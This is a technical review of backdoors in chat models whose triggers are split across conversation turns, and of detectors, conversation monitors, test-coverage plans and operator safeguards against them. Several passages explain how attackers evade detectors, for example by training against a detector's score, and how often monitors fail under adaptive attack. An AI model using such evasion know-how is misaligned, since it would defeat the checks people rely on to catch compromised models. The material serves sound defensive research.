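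The refusal was the only payload tested, and it is easy for a fading correction to handle because it always begins with the same word, in the position where the correction is strongest. By the sixth token the correction's weight has fallen to 0.7%, so it would barely affect a spam link at the end of an answer or a hotel recommendation in the third sentence. Keeping the correction at full strength might work on these payloads, but it would also produce the poorer text that the fading was meant to avoid. The defence could make compliance with a harmful request either more or less likely, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses.

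CleanGen, a similar method, compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours too strongly. When Obidov and colleagues tested it on refusal backdoors in five models, the models still refused 56% to 100% of triggered prompts. Those triggers were all in single prompts, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but correcting probabilities as the model writes clearly does not reliably remove planted refusals.

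### Reading the model's activations

A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger somewhere inside, even if the words look ordinary. LoRAScan, the detector that Obidov and colleagues developed, looks for this recognition in adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original parameters alone. The LoRA type adds a correction to some of the model's matrices:

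output = W × h + c × B × (A × h)

Here h is the internal state that enters the matrix W, and c is a constant. The matrix A compresses h into a short list of numbers, and B expands that list again. LoRAScan monitors the short list. If M is the largest activation over all tokens in the input and m is the average, the spike score at one place in the model is

s = M × log(1 + M / m)

Four tokens with an activation of 1 each give a score of 0.69. If the last token's activation rises to 5, the score increases to 6.3, because the activation is now large and concentrated in one token.

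Before using an adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan calculates how many standard deviations the score at each of these places is from its usual value, averages the results, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the normal range. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

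In tests on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of as many clean ones. Choosing the right places to monitor was essential, since monitoring a random 5% caught only 55% of triggered prompts. One of the five attacks tested was the composite attack, in which several keys must appear in one prompt. Obidov and colleagues report only pooled results, but each attack supplied 2,495 triggered prompts and LoRAScan missed about 188 in total. Even if every miss came from the composite attack, LoRAScan caught at least 92% of that attack's prompts.

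That is encouraging for split triggers, but none of the tests put the parts in different turns. The detector would have to process the whole conversation history, since a message containing only Jeff might look normal inside the model too. A long conversation also contains more tokens than the short prompts used to set the threshold, and one unusual word anywhere could produce a spike. Even without that problem, false alarms would accumulate. If 3.41% of clean inputs fail the check and the checks are independent, a ten-turn conversation has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm:

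1 − 0.9659^10 ≈ 0.29

LoRAScan would be easy to test directly on Tong and colleagues' backdoored models, because they were trained with LoRA. It requires the adapter as a separate file and an original model without a backdoor, so it can't help someone who downloads a model with the two already merged. Obidov and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid sharp spikes.

Other detectors use a classifier trained on the model's internal state to tell triggered prompts from normal ones. These methods usually need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender rarely has, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). For a split trigger, the defender would need whole conversations that contain every part of the trigger.

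Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) split the activations of backdoored models into features and studied triggers that made the models switch languages. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off those in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model rarely stopped the language change. Features in the main stream of information between layers gave more control. An operator can therefore use a feature to detect a trigger and block the reply, even if switching off that feature would leave the backdoor working.

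### Searching for leaked training examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft looks for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Language models tend to memorise training data, so the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the pieces of text that recur most often.

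It then cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs strongly from the normal reply.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

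Its first stage might work well on a split trigger. In Tong and colleagues' data, thousands of conversations end in the same refusal, so a model could easily reproduce one of them in full. A defender who repeatedly saw the same refusal among the leaked replies would have good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing either name.

The second stage is a poor fit because it tests one continuous string placed before a single prompt. John and Jeff are in different messages with a reply between them, and a well-trained backdoor isn't triggered by either name alone. The scanner would have to try pairs of candidates in two separate messages. 200 candidates make 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs, which is still manageable if each pair needs only a few short tests.

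The scanner also benefits because incomplete triggers often work, so it can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time in a small Gemma model. Attackers who use split triggers remove this tolerance by training the model on counterexamples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that the scanner may miss variable or context-dependent triggers if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near misses.

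Topic triggers pose a further difficulty because they have no fixed wording that would recur across outputs. Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 unprompted outputs from the model was related to it. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger such as banking followed by robbery would be hard to recover from leaked text.

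### Reading the parameters without running the model

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect model. The defender needs the trusted base model from which someone made the suspect, and at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, plus one more as a reference. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

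strength(k) = the average size of ΔW × x(k)

where x(k) is the token's usual internal representation at that layer of the base model, and the average covers the matrices that receive it. A large result means that fine-tuning changed how the layer reacts to this token.

Ordinary fine-tuning also strengthens the reaction to some tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal value:

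z(k) = (strength(k) − mean strength in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the token with the highest value. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, that token was part of the trigger phrase. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

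This approach may have an advantage against split triggers because it scores every token separately. A model triggered by John and Jeff together still has to recognise each name, and that may leave a trace in the parameters even though neither name alone changes the reply. The method also found the real trigger even though Khilar's training data included decoy phrases that shared words with it and led to honest answers, much like the counterexamples for a partial trigger. This is only indirect evidence, because all the parts were in one phrase at the start of a prompt. If the trigger were a topic spread over hundreds of words, no single token might score highest, and if it were a turn number, there would be no trigger token to find.

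An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the detector's score as a penalty during backdoor training, and trigger recovery fell from two out of two models to none, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at one place in each of these models, but the combined ranking no longer revealed it.

Model size is another obstacle. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, far smaller than the 7 or 8 billion in most split-trigger experiments. Khilar cites an earlier method that judges whole adapters from their parameters. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes another such method, TRACE, which reached 0.72 on backdoors with triggers, but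 only after its developers gave it examples of backdoored updates.

### Monitors that judge the whole conversation

A monitor can ignore the trigger and ask whether the conversation is becoming dangerous. TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, introduced, is a separate model with 4 billion parameters that checks every reply before the user gets it. Its input in turn t is

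(q_1, r_1, ..., q_(t−1), r_(t−1), q_t, r̃_t)

where the q's are the user's messages, the r's are the replies already delivered, and r̃_t is the proposed new reply. TurnGate either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. It aims to block at the first turn where the conversation would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful plan.

Shen and colleagues built this monitor to detect people who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, with no backdoor involved. They trained and tested it on data from 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity and 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. The table compares it with other monitors on the test dialogues.

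| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: stopped at the right turn | Harmful: stopped too early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2, with the full history and the new reply | 83% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, with the user's messages only | 65% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard, a widely used moderation filter, received the full history and the proposed reply and still missed nearly everything. Giving more text to a filter trained to judge individual messages is therefore not enough. TurnGate interrupted one in six harmless dialogues, although Shen and colleagues had deliberately chosen ones that resemble harmful requests. When an automated attacker could adapt to TurnGate's decisions, 26% of attacks succeeded after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five.

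Some backdoors, such as those in Hao and colleagues' experiments, should be easier to stop than these attacks because the harmful question and the unsafe answer are in one exchange. It is uncertain how often TurnGate would block such an answer, because that depends on the subject. When Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of the harmful dialogues about cybersecurity, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity, and neither training set included robbery.

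When a defence checks the reply also matters. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that judges each reply after the user has received it and uses the result in the next turn. *THRD* argues that in a gradual attack, one partly helpful reply rarely completes the harm. But a backdoor can deliver its whole payload in one reply, so a warning in the next turn would come too late. Averaging the risk over a conversation is also unsuitable, because it can hide a single harmful reply. If nine turns have a risk of 0 and the tenth has a risk of 1, the average is only 0.1. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that rejects such averages even for ordinary multi-turn attacks. It proposes separate checks before and after the model writes its reply.

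All of these monitors would miss needless refusals and biased hotel recommendations, as would a simpler moderation filter. Shen and colleagues treated refusals in their data as turns that brought the attacker no closer to the goal. TurnGate responds to danger by refusing, so it could not correct a needless refusal even if it detected one.

### Checking the reply itself

Some output checks look for signs of a backdoor instead of harmful content. ConfGuard measures the model's confidence as it writes, because a memorised payload often comes out as a run of almost certain tokens. Such a check would work the same way whether the trigger was in one message or split across five. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, ConfGuard caught every triggered refusal on all five models, but it also flagged 6% to 12% of clean prompts. It would probably also catch the fixed refusal used by Tong and colleagues.

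The same check was nearly useless for payloads with varied wording. It caught 9% to 39% of unsafe answers and 0% to 21% of replies with planted negative remarks, while wrongly flagging 32% to 82% of clean prompts. ConfGuard succeeds at catching planted refusals, but it may also flag genuine ones, which tend to use stock phrases that the model writes with high confidence.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a method that checks whether an agent's behaviour fits its task. ReAgent first compares each action with the reasoning the agent wrote just before it. If the agent writes that it needs to find a file and then deletes one, the action doesn't match the reasoning. When the task is finished, the agent reconstructs the user's instruction from its reasoning, and ReAgent compares the result with the real instruction. This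 second comparison may catch an attacker who (to pass the first) includes the payload in the reasoning.

In one test on database tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAgent lowered the attack's success rate to 4%, while the other defences left it above 90%. The triggers were single words in the user's instruction, such as "update". ReAgent checks for mismatches between the instruction, the agent's reasoning and its actions, so splitting the trigger across turns should not make the mismatch smaller. But ReAgent uses the suspect agent as its own judge. If the text it judges contains the full trigger, the backdoor could also distort the judgement. A separate, trusted model would avoid this problem.

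A similar comparison could work in an ordinary chat. Nobody could reconstruct a question about learning Spanish from the reply "I am unable to answer that question", so the mismatch would be obvious. Some refusals are justified, so the check would also have to include whether the request was harmful. It would be much weaker against the travel assistant, because nothing in that one conversation shows that an unaltered model would have recommended a different hotel.

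## How should a multi-turn chat model be tested and run?

A company can look for a backdoor by holding many test conversations with a model and checking for replies that seem wrong. Random tests are good at finding single cues, but they are much less likely to find a trigger with two or three parts.

Suppose a tester has a list of 1,000 possible cues and runs 10,000 conversations. Each has ten user messages, and each message contains a different cue drawn at random from the list. The expected number of conversations with one particular cue is

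10,000 × 10/1,000 = 100

For two particular cues in either order, it is

10,000 × (10 × 9)/(1,000 × 999) ≈ 0.90

If the trigger needs its cues in a fixed order, the number halves for two cues and is divided by six for three, because three cues can come in six orders.

| Trigger | Expected conversations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 100 | almost 100% |
| Two cues, either order | 0.90 | 59% |
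| Two cues, fixed order | 0.45 | 36% |
| Two cues, fixed order, neighbouring messages | 0.09 | 9% |
| Three cues, any order | 0.0072 | 0.7% |
| Three cues, fixed order | 0.0012 | 0.1% |

These figures apply only if the real cues are on the tester's list, the model always produces the payload once the trigger is complete, and the tester recognises the payload. A tester could easily miss a payload such as a slanted hotel recommendation.

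False alarms make the search harder. The version of Mistral-7B that Tong and colleagues trained on the names John and Jeff refused 0.04% of ordinary questions. At that rate, the 100,000 replies in these tests would include about 40 unexplained refusals, perhaps none of them caused by the trigger. The tester would have to replay each one without the earlier messages to see whether the refusal depends on them.

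The same model also refused 11% of the time when John appeared alone. John would be in about 100 of the test conversations, so if his position made no difference, about 11 of them should contain a refusal. For most other cues, the expected number of refusals would be below one. A tester should therefore compare refusal rates for single cues before searching for pairs. This works only on a badly learned trigger. Jeff alone led to refusals less than 1% of the time, which would be much harder to notice.

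### Covering every pair

A tester can do better than chance by planning which cues appear together. The 1,000 cues form 499,500 pairs, and a conversation with ten cues contains 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least

499,500 / 45 = 11,100 conversations

The 10,000 random conversations cover only about 59% of the pairs, because some pairs are repeated. Even after 146,000 random conversations, the tester should expect to have missed one pair.

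A simple plan needs 19,900 conversations. The tester divides the cues into 200 groups of five and holds one conversation for each pair of groups. Any two cues then appear together at least once, whether they are in the same group or different ones. Repeating every conversation with its cues in reverse covers both orders and brings the total to 39,800.

The reversal comes from NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide to testing systems in which the order of events matters, such as a factory controller with several devices to connect. When every test includes every event, two tests cover all ordered pairs, one with the events listed forwards and one with them listed backwards. Covering longer sequences takes more tests. For ten events, NIST gives 14 tests that cover every order of any three events and 72 for any four, while trying all complete orders would take 3,628,800.

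With this method, two conversations of 100 messages would cover every ordered pair of 100 topics, but the method assumes that other events may come between the two in a pair. NIST bases this assumption on reviews of failure reports, where failures usually occurred because one event had happened at some point before another, not necessarily immediately before it. However, the backdoors that Tong and colleagues trained became less reliable when even one ordinary turn separated the parts of the trigger.

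Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, distinguish adjacent from non-adjacent combinations. A ten-message conversation has only nine pairs of adjacent messages, so covering all 999,000 ordered pairs of 1,000 cues in adjacent messages takes at least 111,000 conversations. For 100 topics, the minimum is 1,100 conversations, which a company could easily run, but for 10,000 arbitrary words it is about 11 million. Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on a backdoored chat model.

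### How long should the test conversations be?

Tests that stop after eight turns cannot find a backdoor that starts in the ninth. Lu and colleagues also tried payloads that recur every two, three or four turns, and their definition allows a payload to appear on any set of turns. A tester should therefore check every reply, not just the last. The operator's conversation records are the best guide to how long tests should be. If 1% of conversations last more than 30 turns, a service with a million conversations a day has 10,000 of them daily, and its tests should run for at least 30 turns. Long test conversations can be hard to find, but Lu and colleagues made theirs by joining compatible parts of shorter ones.

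Longer conversations cost more because the model rereads the history before each reply. In the earlier example of a length trigger, the input in turn i had 200i − 50 tokens. Over n turns, the model reads

100n² + 50n tokens

so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. The table shows what a tester could cover with 100 million tokens of input and one cue per message. The pair counts include repeats.

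| Turns | Conversations | Pairs at any distance | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36,000 | 364,000 | 145,000 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 429,000 | 86,000 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 463,000 | 46,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 485,000 | 19,000 |

Lu and colleagues are right that longer tests cover fewer cases if a case is a conversation or a pair of neighbouring cues. But the number of cue pairs at any distance rises slightly, because a long conversation combines many cues. A sensible test plan would use many short conversations to test neighbouring cues and some long ones to test turn numbers, input length and distant cues.

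Saving the model's earlier computations can avoid most of the rereading, so the amount of computation is closer to proportional to the conversation's length. But a person or another model still has to check every reply.

### Choices for the operator

The table lists six safety measures besides testing, with the triggers each could stop and the evidence for it.

| Measure | Triggers it could stop | Cost to users | Evidence |
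|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing training conversations | any planted through the data | none directly | follows from the mechanism |
| Reviewing training code | any planted through the code | none directly | follows from the mechanism |
| Checking a third-party model | depends on the check | none directly | tests mainly on single-prompt triggers |
| Screening whole conversations | any, if the payload looks harmful or odd | delays and wrongly blocked replies | tests mainly on other attacks |
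| Shortening or resetting the history | distant parts, late turns, long inputs | the assistant forgets | indirect, from partial triggers |
| Logging complete conversations | none at first, but it helps to find them | less privacy | follows from the mechanism |

### Tracing the training conversations

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), recommends that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a developer can check that the download matches the original. This check guards against attackers who buy an abandoned web address on a dataset's list of sources and replace the page. It doesn't guard against a crowdworker who submits poisoned conversations before the publisher calculates the hash.

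To deal with that attacker, the developer needs to know who wrote each conversation. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends recording where data came from and how they changed, and tracking each version. A developer who finds one suspicious conversation can then remove everything from the same contributor, including the counterexamples that contain only part of the trigger and look innocent by themselves.

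The developer could also limit how many conversations each person contributes. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 25 accounts to submit 250 poisoned examples, and more accounts to submit the counterexamples. This would help because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

### Reviewing the training code

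Clean data records do not protect a model if the training code replaces the replies during training, as in the turn-number attack. Vassilev and colleagues call defence against attackers who control the training code an open problem. Methods for proving that a program is correct might help, but training involves randomness, so it is hard to state exactly what the program should produce.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends reproducible pipelines and a documented chain of custody for agents, so that others can repeat the training and see who handled each component. A check that takes less work would be to calculate the loss on a few conversations with a separate, trusted program and compare it with the training code's result. Lu and colleagues' altered loss has extra terms, some of which also apply before the ninth turn, so the results should differ even on short conversations. Malicious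 code could report the normal loss while training on another, so comparing the resulting parameter changes would be safer. Lu and colleagues did not test either check.

### Checking someone else's model

A matching hash shows that a model file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. OWASP also warns that some model files contain malicious code that runs when someone loads them. A malware scanner may catch this code, but it won't find a backdoor in the model's parameters. The scanners described in the previous section are designed to find such backdoors.

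Tests should use the exact version of the model that users will get. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once someone compresses it by storing its parameters less precisely. Tests should also use the finished product's chat template. When Lu and colleagues rewrote the chat format, their payload almost disappeared, so a tester using a different format could easily miss such a backdoor.

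### Screening whole conversations

Once the model is in use, the monitors described in the previous section can check each reply together with the full conversation history. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a monitor may fail in the same cases as the model it checks. An operator should be especially careful with a monitor fine-tuned from the same third-party model, because it could contain the same backdoor.

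### Shortening or resetting the history

A split trigger is incomplete if the software leaves the message with the first part out of the model's input, even if the user can still see that message on the screen. In the attack by Hao and colleagues, for example, the first part is the banking question.

Tests of partial triggers give a rough idea of how well shortening the conversation history would work, because a conversation that has lost the first part of the trigger contains only the second. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the second part alone led to a refusal in about 2% of tests on Mistral-7B and 22% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 94% and 80% for the full trigger. Shortening the history would therefore have nearly disabled the backdoor on Mistral-7B and weakened it on Llama-3-8B.

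But removing old messages blocks the trigger only if one part is gone before the other arrives. Suppose the software sends the model only the last five user messages and their replies. Two trigger parts can be in 45 pairs of positions among ten user messages, and in 30 of these both parts fit in the same five-message window. An attacker who puts the parts in neighbouring messages can defeat any limit that keeps at least two user messages.

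A limit of eight turns should prevent a backdoor that starts in the ninth, since the model gets the turn number from the history it receives. This is an inference, because none of the seven defences that Lu and colleagues tested shortens the history. The attacker could also choose the fourth turn instead. A limit on total length should likewise stop a length trigger, but the operator doesn't know the threshold, and one long document could exceed it in the first message.

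A travel assistant that keeps only the last five messages will lose a budget mentioned in the first and recommend hotels the user can't afford. Clearing the history only when the user changes tasks would be less annoying. It would separate trigger cues in a question about banking and a later one about robbery, but not two cues within the same task.

Some products replace old messages with a summary. The summary would probably omit names such as John and Jeff but might keep the topic, such as banking, so a topic trigger could survive. An attacker who is also the user can mention the missing part of the trigger again. Shorter histories therefore mainly protect innocent users who supply a trigger by accident.

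If an operator does shorten the history, any monitor should still receive the full conversation. Otherwise, the same limit could hide a gradual jailbreak.

### Logging complete conversations

Vassilev and colleagues recommend logging to detect and respond to attacks made through prompts. Split triggers are another case where logs would help, provided the logs contain the whole conversation.

Suppose five users get the same strange refusal. If a name appears in 1% of ordinary conversations, the chance that it appears in five unrelated ones is

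0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

so John and Jeff would both stand out. An operator who had stored only the message before each refusal would find Jeff but not John. The log should also include the model's replies, the system prompt, the labels from the chat template and the model version, because the trigger might be a word in an earlier reply or the number of turns.

A developer who knows both names can search the training data for conversations that contain them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related method called poison forensics, which traces an attack found in use back to the training examples responsible. If the developer kept records of the contributors, they could also identify who supplied those examples.

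Storing conversations is cheap. A ten-turn conversation of about 2,000 tokens takes up less than 10 kilobytes, so a million would fit in 10 gigabytes. The bigger concern is privacy, since people discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots. An operator could reduce the risk by deleting ordinary conversations after a few weeks and restricting who can read the rest, but a backdoor that users report months later would then be harder to investigate.

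### What official guidance recommends

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance. Besides hashes, it covers filtering training data, inspecting models and detecting triggers while the model is in use. It describes the trigger in a poisoned language model as a word or phrase. It discusses multi-turn conversations in connection with jailbreaks, using Crescendo as the example. It notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

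OWASP's 2025 guidance lists ten measures against poisoning but does not mention multi-turn triggers. Of these, vetting data suppliers, tracking versions and watching for anomalous outputs would all help against a split trigger. Other measures, such as connecting the model to reference documents to reduce invented facts, have little to do with backdoors. The list also gives federated learning as an example of adversarial testing, but federated learning is a way to train a model on data held by many separate parties.

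OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place, and the entry now also covers attacks on fine-tuning. A vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and data on real incidents makes up the rest. The ranking therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns, so the lower place is weak evidence that poisoning has become less common.

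The 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model does little damage. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model as an untrusted component, citing machine-learning principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Asking the user to confirm every email, as suggested earlier for the length trigger, would work just as well if the trigger were a word, a pair of topics or the ninth turn. It would not prevent a needless refusal or a slanted hotel recommendation, because in those cases the reply itself does the harm.
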